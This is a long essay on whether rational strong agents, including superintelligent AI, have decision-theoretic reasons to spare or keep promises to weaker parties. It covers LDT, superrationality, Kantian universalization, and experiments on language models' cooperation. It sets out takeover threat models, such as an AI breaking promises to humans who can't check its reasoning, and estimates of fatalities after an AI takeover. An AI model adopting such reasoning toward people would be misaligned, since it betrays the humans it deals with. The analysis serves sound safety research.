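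Barasz and colleagues use the example of a cold to defend PrudentBot's exploitation of agents that always cooperate. You are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends or stay at home. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, where it might have started an outbreak, but it hasn't. The payoffs make this a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks they owe it to the virus to go out. The researchers admit that the example is facetious, and add that if the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, you might well negotiate with it.

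Most people would feel worse about robbing hospitable neighbours than about starving a virus of new hosts, but they also care more about neighbours. If the newcomers cared enough about their neighbours, they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Promises to people who can't check them

A weak party may have some power at first and lose it later. Suppose the newcomers arrive with empty fuel tanks and promise to leave their neighbours' cities alone in return for fuel. Once they have refuelled, nobody can stop them from digging.

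LDT can favour keeping such a promise. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if she believes he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. CDT and EDT agents would see no point in paying once safe. The driver can tell, so she leaves them to die. An FDT agent pays and lives. When he pays, the driver has no more power over him than the weak agent has in the one-sided game, but her earlier decision to rescue him depended on whether he would pay.

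The driver doesn't have to be such a good judge of character. Suppose the man values his life at $1 million, the driver wants $1,000, and the driver judges people correctly with probability *a*. If the man is someone who pays, he can expect 999,000*a* dollars. If he isn't, he can expect 1,000,000(1 − *a*). Paying is the better policy if *a* is above about 50.03 percent. If the driver wanted $500,000, *a* would have to be above two thirds, so a poor judge of character can still secure a small payment but not a large one.

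A driver who stops for everybody gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay. Neither does a driver who thinks there is an even chance that the hitchhiker is honest and stops on those odds, because she would also have stopped for a cheat. In the same way, if the neighbours would have refuelled any visitors who made an attractive enough promise, the newcomers lose nothing by breaking theirs.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates this argument with the example of used cars. A dealer who can tell which customers understand cars can be honest with mechanics and sell broken cars to everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to treat people like the gullible customers, because we can't tell how it will reason once it is much more capable. The newcomers could likewise break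 every promise to their neighbours, keep every promise to civilizations that understand them, and remain good trading partners for those civilizations.

If Anyone Builds It also compares gaining supremacy to reaching the last round of a repeated game. European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, and the damage to their reputation evidently didn't deter them. Other rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously even after their support was no longer needed. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute such generosity largely to a sense of honour that humans happened to evolve, which they don't expect every intelligent agent to share.

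However, the neighbours might not have to read the newcomers' minds if they understood decision theory well enough to work out whether LDT agents keep promises of this kind. They could then provide fuel only if the answer was yes. Their decision would depend on the same reasoning as the newcomers', just as two calculators' answers depend on the same arithmetic. This seems right in principle, but the neighbours would have to know that the newcomers really follow LDT and aren't pretending to. They would also have to be willing to refuse the fuel if the answer was no, even with frightening newcomers in orbit.

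### When others protect the rock

Soares grants that an LDT agent would sometimes cooperate with a rock. Suppose that 10 percent of the opponents it might meet are rocks. The other 90 percent cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With Lewis's payoffs, an agent that always cooperates gets $1,000,000 every time. An agent that exploits rocks gets $1,001,000 from each rock and $1,000 from everyone else, or $101,000 on average. An LDT agent should therefore cooperate with rocks, even though a rock behaves the same way whatever the agent does.

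With these payoffs, sparing rocks is better even if only slightly more than one opponent in a thousand would punish you for exploiting them. With the payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 used earlier for Gauthier's argument, more than half would have to punish you. The required share depends on how much the punishers can withhold and how much there is to take from the rocks, which is why Soares counts opponents by what they control. Suppose the newcomers would gain 100 units by robbing their neighbours, and a hundred small civilizations would then refuse to trade with them. If each one's trade is worth half a unit to them, the newcomers lose 50 units and still have a net gain of 50. A single civilization whose trade was worth 200 units could stop them, provided it could find out or predict what they did.

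Soares agrees here with defenders of cooperation down a hierarchy, such as Drescher and Oesterheld, that the newcomers should spare their neighbours if doing so makes powerful third parties sufficiently more likely to treat the newcomers well. Oesterheld attributes this link to shared reasoning rather than punishment, but LDT allows for both. The condition is still *d* × *b* > *c*, but *d* and *b* now describe the third party.

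Oesterheld and Soares disagree about what the powerful third parties are like. Oesterheld imagines many civilizations that don't know whether a more powerful one exists and are all wondering whether to show mercy to weaker ones. Soares imagines agents that cooperate with each other because each can tell what the others will do, and that see nothing wrong with robbing an agent that, like a rock, acts the same whatever they do. He thinks such an agent can avoid being robbed by making its behavior depend on theirs, and he is confident that the universe is not full of agents who would avenge it.

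Decision theory doesn't settle which of them is right. Barasz and colleagues note that a program can reward or punish others for any feature of their code. One of their examples, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. They say you shouldn't expect to meet such a program in nature, but they have no formal argument for this. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory is safe from someone who punishes you for what you did in a different problem. They claim only that FDT seems to do best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends solely on how you behave in that problem.

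There is some reason to think protectors of rocks would be rare. In Lewis's game, a protector that defects against a robber who would have cooperated with it gives up $999,000, because both get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. It needs a motive to do this, such as affection for the weak or fear that someone stronger will one day see it as a rock. Oesterheld's civilizations have that fear. But neither he nor Soares has evidence about real alien civilizations, and Soares's confidence seems hard to justify.

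### Threats from the weak

People with nothing to give may still be able to do damage. The neighbours could put explosives in their mines and threaten to bury the metals unless the newcomers go away. Soares thinks this would fail because LDT agents don't give in to threats. He defines a threat as a commitment to harm someone to change what they do, even though doing so leaves you worse off.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the reason with a case of blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents would pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million, so they get blackmailed. An FDT agent would refuse, so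 the blackmailer doesn't start the program.

Refusing is still the better policy if her mistakes are rare enough. If she wrongly starts the program against 0.09 percent of the agents who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than $1,000. But if she made this mistake 1 percent of the time, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, and an FDT agent with nothing else to consider should pay. A weak party might therefore succeed if it were reckless enough to threaten even those who are very unlikely to give in.

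Soares answers that if the newcomers gave in to reckless people, cleverer people would make themselves reckless and hide that they had done it on purpose. Suppose 20 other blackmailers would each demand $1,000 from an agent that pays but would leave alone one that refuses. Paying them and the reckless blackmailer would cost $21,000, while refusing would lose $10,000 on average to the reckless one, so refusing is better. As with the rock, the right choice depends on which other agents it might face, and Soares accepts that an LDT agent could give in if nobody else would learn to exploit it.

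He also doubts that the weak would really be so reckless. People usually propose a threat because they think it might work. To move an LDT agent, they would have to be willing to carry it out even if they knew that it wouldn't work, when doing so would only hurt them. (He raised a similar objection to some simulation payments, which he thought amounted to threats.)

The definition excludes some harmful acts. When an AI takes everything, Thompson's subjects stop mining zinc because the work no longer benefits them. Likewise, the neighbours might genuinely prefer burying their metals to seeing robbers enjoy them. The newcomers would then have to treat the explosives as a fact about the mines, like a risk of flooding, and they might do better to make a deal or to disarm the explosives first.

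### Agents that care slightly

Greenblatt accepts Soares's argument that decision theory alone wouldn't lead an AI to give people a large share of the universe, but he thinks the argument doesn't rule out an AI that cares about them slightly. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that an AI that had taken over would probably need less than a billionth of its eventual resources to keep humanity alive, so a very weak motive could be enough. He guesses there is about an 85 percent chance that it would have such a motive, either because it cares a little itself or because others who care would compensate it.

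Yudkowsky had already argued, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), that being able to spare something easily isn't a reason to give it away. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap big enough to light the Earth would mean giving up about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

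A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made the related objection that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending one percent of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant being willing to make the small sacrifice when the time came. He thinks many people care about others in this way, since even someone who wanted to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

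*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that an agent might care about people in a way those people would hate. Someone who loves nature might still want to remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around might want to change them first.

Even if Greenblatt is right, it doesn't follow that rational agents spare the weak because they are rational. Suppose digging up the neighbours' cities is worth 10 units to the newcomers, and they value their neighbours' survival at 12. They will leave the cities alone. Another civilization reasons equally well from the same evidence but values the neighbours' survival at 8, so it digs. The two civilizations act differently only because they want different things. If a third party cares about the neighbours and pays the newcomers to spare them, the newcomers have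 a selfish reason to do so, but the neighbours still survive because someone cares about them.

Some people hope that updatelessness could make up for a lack of kindness. An updateless agent might choose its policy as if it didn't yet know whether it wanted metals or wanted to keep its home, and so pick one that served both goals. This requires more of the newcomers than imagining that they might have been weak, because they would also have to imagine having different goals. They would then need a way to weigh goals they don't have against the one they do, which instrumental rationality doesn't provide. Newcomers who already know that they want metals would also get fewer of them by adopting such a policy, unless it led others to treat them better.

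## Whether a strong agent's choice is linked to the choices of those who could help it

If the newcomers care nothing for their neighbours and expect nobody to find out what they do, they have a reason to show mercy only if doing so is evidence that someone stronger will show mercy to them. It is much harder to explain why two civilizations that have never met would make correlated choices than to put a correlation of 10 percentage points into a formula.

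### Buhler's conditions

Buhler (2022), in *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked how alike two players must be before superrationality gives them a reason to cooperate. He calls their decisions "entangled" if one player's choice is evidence that the other makes the same choice. On his account, Alice should cooperate with Bob only if she thinks it likely enough that:

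- they have compatible decision theories
- they form beliefs in similar ways, so that similar evidence leads them to similar conclusions
- they have seen compatible evidence
- superrational reasoning is correct, so that a link between their decisions is a reason to cooperate.

A CDT agent and its exact copy meet the first three conditions but still defect, because neither thinks the link between their choices matters. A CDT agent and an EDT agent can't be entangled in this game, because if you told them both that they were, the CDT agent would defect and the EDT agent would cooperate, so you would be wrong.

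How likely entanglement must be for Alice to cooperate depends on the payoffs. In an appendix, *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, Buhler supposes that mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays the defector 4 and the cooperator 0. Alice should then cooperate if she thinks the chance that their decisions are entangled is more than one in three. If defecting against a cooperator pays 5, the threshold is between one third and one half, depending on how likely Bob is to cooperate if they aren't entangled. With Lewis's payoffs, it is only one in a thousand.

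Entanglement requires all of the first three conditions to hold, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. If Alice gives each an independent 50 percent chance, the chance that all three hold is 12.5 percent. That is enough in Lewis's game but not in either of Buhler's.

A commenter objected that only the players' beliefs matter. If Alice and Bob both believe they have the same beliefs and decide the same way, they should cooperate, however they came to believe it. Buhler replied that believing two choices are linked doesn't make them linked. If Bob cooperates with everybody, Alice may think his choice depends on hers, but he would still cooperate if she defected. The commenter seems right about what Alice should do given her beliefs, but newcomers who reason well would want to know whether such a belief was true before they gave up the metals.

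The power gap that matters most here is between the newcomers and civilizations stronger than they are, since a link with their neighbours alone doesn't help them. Compatible evidence is probably the hardest condition to meet across that gap, because power and knowledge tend to go together. A much stronger civilization has probably explored more of the universe, and may have good evidence that nobody is stronger than it is. It may long ago have stopped wondering what a stronger civilization would do to it, while the newcomers still wonder. Even if it reasons exactly as the newcomers do, it may reach a different conclusion because it knows something they don't.

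A civilization only slightly ahead of the newcomers would meet Buhler's conditions more easily. But it would also be less likely to have the newcomers at its mercy, so they would gain less from its restraint.

### Whether values and decisions go together

ECL needs links between agents with different goals. DiGiovanni suspects these links are comparatively weak, and sketches a model of decision-making that supports it. He doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and thinks the same is probably true of superintelligent ones.

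One argument for his view is that if two minds are so alike that one's choice is evidence about the other's, they probably share genes, experiences or a design, which also shape what they want. Similarly, two animals that look and behave almost exactly alike usually have a recent common ancestor, though unrelated species occasionally evolve the same features. For example, if I face a dilemma this afternoon, my choice is probably better evidence of what I would have chosen this morning than of what an alien who happens to accept EDT would choose.

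On the other side, Finnveden points out in *Implications of ECL* that the argument for cooperating is almost the same whatever your values are. For example, some people mainly want to prevent suffering, and others mainly want to create as much happiness as possible. Each group faces the same considerations, with the names swapped, when deciding whether to help the other. *Meta-agentic Prisoner's Dilemmas* similarly argues that two players can have the same beliefs about the situation and the same way of making decisions without sharing any values.

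Finnveden also gives a reason to doubt his argument. A person's choice may mainly be evidence about people who are especially similar to them and react to such arguments in the same way, and shared values may be part of that similarity. He is uncertain but guesses that his decisions give at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. He expects weaker links with aliens, and even weaker links with AI systems whose goals their makers didn't intend, because the minds and circumstances of both probably differ more from ours.

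Under his earlier condition for a deal between two large groups, if each group's link with the other is 10 percent as strong as the links within it, their leverages must multiply to more than 100. This holds if each side can give the other more than ten units of benefit for every unit it gives up. If the links between groups are only 1 percent as strong, that threshold rises from ten units to a hundred. In Lewis's game each side can give a thousand, so a deal would still be possible. DiGiovanni's doubt could therefore easily rule out most realistic deals, though not every deal.

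The doubt is less of a problem for the argument from the donation ladder. The newcomers want metals for themselves, and a stronger civilization may want them for itself. They would be rivals with the same kind of goal, perhaps because they had similar histories. If selfish conquerors' choices are linked mainly to those of other selfish conquerors, the newcomers have the link they need. Unlike ECL, the ladder doesn't require different goals, because two agents with the same selfish goal can each want the other's restraint.

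### Learning more about the others

Once you know what someone has done, your own choice gives you no further evidence about it. Finnveden notes that people who follow EDT can influence only what they haven't yet learned, so gaining information can reduce their power. A strong agent is likely to have a lot of information. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld considers an AI that knows in great detail how humans behave. It might not need to cooperate, because its choice could no longer make human cooperation seem more likely.

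Oesterheld again answers with precommitment. He thinks such an AI will probably understand superrationality before it can work out how many humans across the universe cooperate. He may be right, but the AI's choice would still have to be linked to others' choices at that earlier stage, because it has a reason to commit only if committing is evidence that others will too.

Other information can make cooperation easier. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes two players who can each pay $1 to send the other $3. They think their correlation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, and cheap evidence will show them which it is. If they pay without looking, each expects to lose 10 cents. If they look and pay only when the correlation is 0.5, each expects to gain 25 cents, minus the cost of looking.

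Finnveden argues that evidence of this kind doesn't weaken links on average. It may show that a link is stronger or weaker than the players thought, but they can't expect either in advance. His argument assumes that nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice. It also excludes cases where you learn your own choice before you assess the link, because a choice already fixed can't depend on anyone else's.

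His most surprising result concerns links that run in only one direction. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice is evidence about Bob's, so that he is 50 percentage points more likely to make the corresponding choice, but is no evidence about Carol's. Bob thinks the same about Carol, and Carol thinks the same about Alice. If Alice helps Bob, that is evidence that Bob will help Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she helps Carol, that is evidence that Bob will help Alice. So Alice should help Carol, the person whose choice is evidence about Alice's.

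Now suppose that each of these links is equally likely to be perfect or not to exist, and that anyone can pay 10 cents to find out which is true of one link.

| When Alice helps Carol | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| **Only if Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's** | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| **Only if Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's** | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

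If Alice checks whether her choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob will check whether his is evidence about Carol's, and half the time he will send Alice nothing. She does better by checking whether Carol's choice is evidence about her own. Bob will then check whether Alice's choice is evidence about his, and whenever it is, he will send her the money. Finnveden calls the conclusion "quite wild" and says he still finds it puzzling.

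This result is discouraging for the weaker civilization. Finnveden thinks you probably have no reason of this kind to help someone who doesn't see their own choice as evidence about yours. This applies to the neighbours if they have no choice to make. Like the last player on the donation ladder, they would then benefit only from a policy that didn't single them out.

Learning your rank can also end a deal, as it does on the donation ladder, even if the correlation stays the same. Finnveden doesn't expect this to be very hard to fix, but he knows of no neat procedure for fixing it.

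### Reflection and self-modification

Thinking harder can also change how closely two agents' choices are linked. The choices of two people who act on instinct may be closely linked because they have the same instincts. If one of them stops to ask what her choice indicates about his, he may not be asking the same question. Her choice is then evidence mainly about people who did ask it. A strong agent that deliberates far longer than all others might find that its choice is very weak evidence about theirs.

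But reflection could also strengthen a link if it leads good reasoners to the same answer. Two agents that have both thought the problem through might then be more alike than two that have only just heard of it.

A strong agent may also be able to change how it reasons, or build a successor that reasons differently. Buhler's second condition excludes agents that can change how they form beliefs independently of each other. In Finnveden's example of agents choosing their successors, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play for them, and each program can pay $1 to send the other player $10. They can choose either a program that always defects or an updateless one. Two updateless programs would almost certainly make the same choice.

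Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob will choose the updateless program. If she chose it too, her program would cooperate, because it would calculate an expected gain of 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice thinks her choice of program is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his program will do. So from her point of view, cooperating would only cost her $1. If she follows EDT, she chooses the program that defects.

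Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to help those whose choices were linked to the agent's own when it made the choice. The newcomers might therefore build the machines that take over their affairs to ignore any link with stronger civilizations, even if the machines' choices were closely linked to those of such civilizations.

### Experiments on people and language models

There is little direct evidence about how people respond to such links. Most of Hofstadter's friends defected even though he had told them they were all about equally bright. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) cites a 2004 study which found that people are more helpful to strangers who share irrelevant features with them, such as a birthday. Their helpfulness seems to reflect a liking for similar people more than a calculation about what those people will do.

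Researchers have more evidence about language models. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a set of questions that tests how well models reason about Newcomb-like problems and which decision theory they favour. They found that more capable models tended to favour EDT more. Anthropic reported the same pattern in 2026 when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7.

Language models may agree on a view that supports cooperation because they learn from much of the same text, including the same arguments about decision theory. Their agreement therefore may not show that better reasoners would converge on that view without having read that text, as a civilization on another planet would have to.

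Kundu and colleagues tested whether models act on similarity. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent. Each model made ten choices at each similarity level. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Models | Response to the similarity score |
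|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, with the change complete by 60 to 80 percent |
| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Defected at every level |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, then fell back to none |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

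In their written reasoning, the models nearly always mentioned maximizing their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players, which suggests that they weren't cooperating out of kindness. Superrational arguments became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a CDT agent, treating the other player's choice as independent even at 100 percent similarity.

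An agent can act on a link between its choice and others' choices for purely selfish reasons. But models with the same information still gave different answers about whether the link mattered. A strong agent therefore can't assume that everyone who reasons competently about the problem will choose as it does.

Many of the models were also poor judges of which similarities matter. They cooperated about as often whether the researchers said the similarity score came from answers to moral dilemmas, decision problems or science questions. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized that a score based on coin tosses or die rolls was meaningless, and even so, when that score was 100 percent, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. When models read each other's answers and reasoning and rated how similar they were, they usually gave high scores, even on very hard exam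 questions that they had answered quite differently.

Kundu and colleagues say that their results are unlikely to settle how an ideally rational agent should choose. An ideal agent wouldn't mistake coin tosses for evidence about another player, but it might still conclude that even a real correlation is no reason to cooperate. Experiments can show how actual reasoners respond to such a correlation, but a defender of causal decision theory can say that the models that cooperated were mistaken.

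Training can also change which view a model holds. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 2, and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the others, and reinforced those that did better than average.

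This procedure rewards defection, even though the copies would each score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected. If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, each defecting answer scores about 1.07 points on average and each cooperating answer about −0.07, so training makes defection more common.

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions from Oesterheld and colleagues' set, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. When the researchers asked Kimi 20 times about cooperating with a copy, it never said this was irrational before training, but said so 18 times afterwards.

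The researchers designed this training to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. But the same pressure could exist wherever agents succeed by outperforming those around them. A civilization that became powerful this way may have learned to ignore the kind of link that would give it a reason to spare the newcomers.

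## Whether the strong can write a rule that leaves out the weak

Even if the newcomers accept that they should act as they would have all agents like them act, they still have to decide which agents are like them and what those agents are all doing. The rule "leave other people's land alone" would require them to leave, but "take land from anyone who can't resist" would let them dig, and they could happily wish for every civilization as strong as theirs to do the same. Kant's test, superrationality and policies chosen before one knows one's rank all have this problem.

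### A principle made to fit the strong

*Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quotes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man steals a wallet from a woman who happens to be wearing white, eating strawberries and finishing Spinoza's *Ethics*. His maxim is to steal in exactly those circumstances. Hardly anyone will get the chance, so he can will that everybody follow the maxim, and his theft seems to pass Kant's universal law test.

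Kantians usually reply that this isn't the thief's maxim. He would have taken the woman's wallet even if she had worn blue and been reading a newspaper, so her clothes and the strawberries play no part in his plan. *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions* (2014) presents Kant's formula as the solution to such puzzles, because it tests the maxim someone acts on and not every true description of the act. The thief's maxim is something like "steal when I can get away with it". He can't will that as a law, because it would let others steal his own wallet.

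The newcomers pass this check. They probably wouldn't dig if their neighbours had weapons that could destroy the fleet. The neighbours' weakness is therefore a real part of the newcomers' reason for digging, and "take what I can when no one can resist" is an honest statement of their maxim.

In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2004) describes a white hotel owner in the age of segregation who excludes black guests. He can will that every hotel owner do the same, because every hotel owner around him already does. He can also will that everyone believe this is right. Parfit says the same about slave-owners, and about rich people who give nothing to the poor. The Golden Rule has us ask "What if they did that to me?", but Kant's formula has us ask "What if everyone did that?", and members of a powerful group may know that even then nobody would do it to them.

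Describing the act more neutrally doesn't help much. One could say that a rich man who gives nothing to the poor is giving nothing to people whose financial position is the opposite of his. If everyone did that, the poor would give nothing to the rich. But as Parfit points out, the rich would be content with this, because the poor have nothing to give. The newcomers could likewise accept a law that lets the weak rob the strong whenever they can.

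A Kantian could insist on a broader maxim, such as "take whatever I want", but broad maxims can condemn acts that aren't wrong. Parfit imagines an egoist whose only maxim is to do whatever would be best for himself. He can't will that everyone follow it, because he would suffer from other people's egoism. Kant's formula then implies that he acts wrongly even when he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Parfit would drop maxims and test what a person intentionally does, including any morally relevant features of the act. This seems sensible, but we would still have to decide whether a victim's helplessness is morally relevant, which is the sort of question the test was meant to help answer.

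Another reply is that you must will the law as someone who would live under it. Korsgaard notes that Kant asked whether you could will your maxim as a law for a system of nature "of which you yourself were a part". But the newcomers would be part of that world as a strong civilization. They would have something to fear from the law only if they might become weak, so this reply raises the dispute between Sidgwick and Herman again.

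Parfit thought the Golden Rule did better here, because a slave-owner has to suppose that he will be a slave. He later revised Kant's formula to say that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance *everyone* could rationally will. This gives the neighbours a veto, and they would surely use it against a principle that lets the newcomers take their land.

On the narrow view of rationality, though, the newcomers have a veto too. Parfit discusses a similar difficulty in a case where rescuers can save either a stranger's life or your leg. If all your reasons came from your desires, and you would rather keep your leg, you couldn't rationally consent to their saving the stranger. Parfit concludes that we should reject this view of reasons. If it were right, newcomers who want only metals couldn't rationally will a principle that kept them out of the mines. Parfit's revision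 protects the neighbours only if the newcomers have reasons to care about people regardless of what they want.

### A class that contains only the strong

A superrational agent can try something like this by choosing which agents to count as similar to itself. The newcomers might say that their choice is evidence only about what is chosen by civilizations that have a helpless neighbour and that nobody else can threaten. If all of those civilizations dig, none of them loses anything.

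But they have less freedom here than the man with the wallet. Whether a stranger's choice is linked to mine depends on how we both reason, so I can't break the link by leaving the stranger off a list. The link depends on the reasoning that actually produced my choice, which may not be the reasoning I would like to claim.

*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a commentary on Oesterheld's paper, defines "superrationalizing" as thinking that you follow one rule when a different one guides you. It illustrates this with two imaginary groups. The Straightforwardists want things that most other cooperators want too, so they see no need to think hard about anyone's unusual goals. The Complicatedists have unusual goals themselves, so they take special care of people whose goals are even rarer, and hope that others will do the same for them. Each group expects everyone else to adopt its rule. But each chose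 its rule because of its own position, and cooperators in other positions don't have that reason.

The newcomers could easily make this mistake. Suppose they have left their home planet, their neighbours haven't, and they decide that a civilization deserves mercy once it has done so. If they picked this rule because they pass it, their real method was to draw a line somewhere below themselves, even though the rule sounds general. A stronger civilization using the same method might require travel between galaxies.

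Not every limit is self-serving in this way. The commentary points out that it is much easier to work out what three other groups want than what three hundred do, so an agent may reasonably concentrate on those it knows best. If anything, this limit would favour the neighbours, whom the newcomers can study up close.

### Cutting off the lowest ranks

We can use the donation ladder to calculate what an exclusion costs. As before, 100 players with perfectly correlated choices can each keep $2 or give the next player $5. Before anyone knows her position, a rule of always giving is worth $4.95 to each player.

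Now suppose they consider giving only if the next player is not one of the bottom ten. Players 90 to 99 would then keep their money. Each cancelled gift saves the giver $2 but deprives someone of $5. The ten cancelled gifts leave the group $30 worse off, so each player's expected payoff falls by 30 cents to $4.65. (Player 100 has nobody to give to, and gives up her $2 for nothing under either rule.) In general, if help costs *c* and is worth *b*, excluding a fraction *f* of the players lowers everyone's expected payoff by

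*f*(*b* − *c*).

While rank is unknown, the exclusion is therefore a bad idea whenever help is worth more than it costs.

This changes if the players find out who is in the top 90. Those players lose no gifts by excluding the rest, and player 90 saves $2, so on average they gain a little. If they then find out who is in the top 80, those players gain by excluding players 81 to 90, and so on for each smaller group at the top.

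| Players excluded | Average for all 100 players | Average above the new line, before this exclusion | Average above the new line, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $4.95 | – | – |
| **91 to 100** | $4.65 | $4.94 | $4.97 |
| **81 to 100** | $4.35 | $4.94 | $4.96 |
| **11 to 100** | $2.25 | $4.50 | $4.70 |

Each exclusion benefits the players above the new cutoff, but by the last row the average for the whole group has fallen by more than half. The top ten can keep excluding players one at a time until nobody gives anything.

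Each exclusion requires new information about rank. A player who knows only that she is in the top 90 would lose about 33 cents on average by excluding players 81 to 90 as well, because she might be one of them. Agents with only a rough idea of their rank might therefore stop after the first exclusion or two, but those at the bottom would still be left out.

The gains above the line are small because only one player above it has a neighbour below it. Oesterheld's donation tree is probably closer to how power works. Each player can give up $5 so that at least three players further down get $2 each. A player well above the line might be able to help only players below it, and she would then save the whole $5 by excluding them.

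The newcomers can begin excluding the weak without knowing their own rank. Any agent deciding whether to spare someone weaker already knows that it isn't the weakest, so every agent that faces this decision can exclude the very weakest without risk to itself.

Oesterheld thinks looking for exclusions like these is dangerous, because if we search for rules that benefit us at the expense of other superrational agents, we have reason to expect them to do the same. Besides what they would gain by excluding the bottom tenth, the newcomers should consider what they would learn about stronger civilizations from their own willingness to look for a convenient line. He applies the same warning to goals that are awkward to help with, such as wanting a proof of some theorem to exist just once. Other cooperators could save themselves trouble by ignoring such goals, but this makes it more likely that someone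 else will ignore theirs.

This is a good reply to an agent that may face someone more powerful and whose search is linked to theirs. It gives no reason to player 1, since nobody is more powerful than her. It is also weaker against a rule that favours everyone with any power, such as "spare only those who can do something for somebody". A stronger civilization using this rule would still spare the newcomers, so the newcomers can use it against a helpless neighbour without expecting to suffer from it.

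### The exclusion that seems to cost nothing

Oesterheld thinks cooperators can safely exclude one group, the agents that don't cooperate superrationally at all. Anyone who accepts the argument and acts on it knows that this exclusion won't affect her, and the agents whose choices are linked to hers know the same about themselves. A reader's comment on *Acausal normalcy* similarly limits the partners to those who honestly try to work out the shared norms and follow them, which excludes people who try to exploit the arrangement.

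Requiring superrational reasoning excludes many beings. Oesterheld's example is Alice, who follows causal decision theory and would defect even against her own copy. Many philosophers agree with her. Few if any young children or animals reason superrationally either. Oesterheld cares about all of them for their own sake, and he concludes that superrationality and ordinary morality disagree strongly about who matters.

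It is less clear how the argument applies to people who have never considered it. Oesterheld cites experiments by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which players defected 97 percent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84 percent when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63 percent when they didn't know. Perhaps some players sensed that their own choice was evidence about the other's, and lost that reason to cooperate once they knew what the other had chosen. But the usual explanation is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this kind.

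He accepts that superrationality comes in degrees, and that an agent gains more by helping those whose choices are more closely linked to its own. For example, two AI systems built on the same decision theory may be more closely linked than two people. So a cutoff based on reasoning can move, just like one based on rank. Agents with an exact theory could exclude those with only a vague intuition, and agents with a better theory could then exclude those with the exact one.

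The exclusion is also safe only for those who already reason this way. Every superrational adult was once an infant, and every superrational civilization once lacked the idea. Suppose a civilization starts with a 20 percent chance of meeting a stronger one before it discovers superrationality, and a 50 percent chance of later meeting one that hasn't discovered it yet. If the victim of a robbery loses 5 and the robber gains 1, the exclusion has an expected loss of 1 and an expected gain of 0.5. An updateless agent that judged its policy from that starting point would therefore want to include the young, assuming stronger civilizations adopt the same policy. An agent that judges from its current position has no such reason, because it can't become young again. This argument also gives no reason to include animals such as cows, which never become superrational.

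### Who counts for Kant and for Korsgaard

Kant draws the line elsewhere. Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* (2004) explains that on his view we can have duties only to a being whose will can obligate us, and that only beings able to make moral laws for themselves have such a will. By this standard, Alice and the neighbours count fully, even though Alice defects against her copy and even if none of the neighbours has heard of superrationality.

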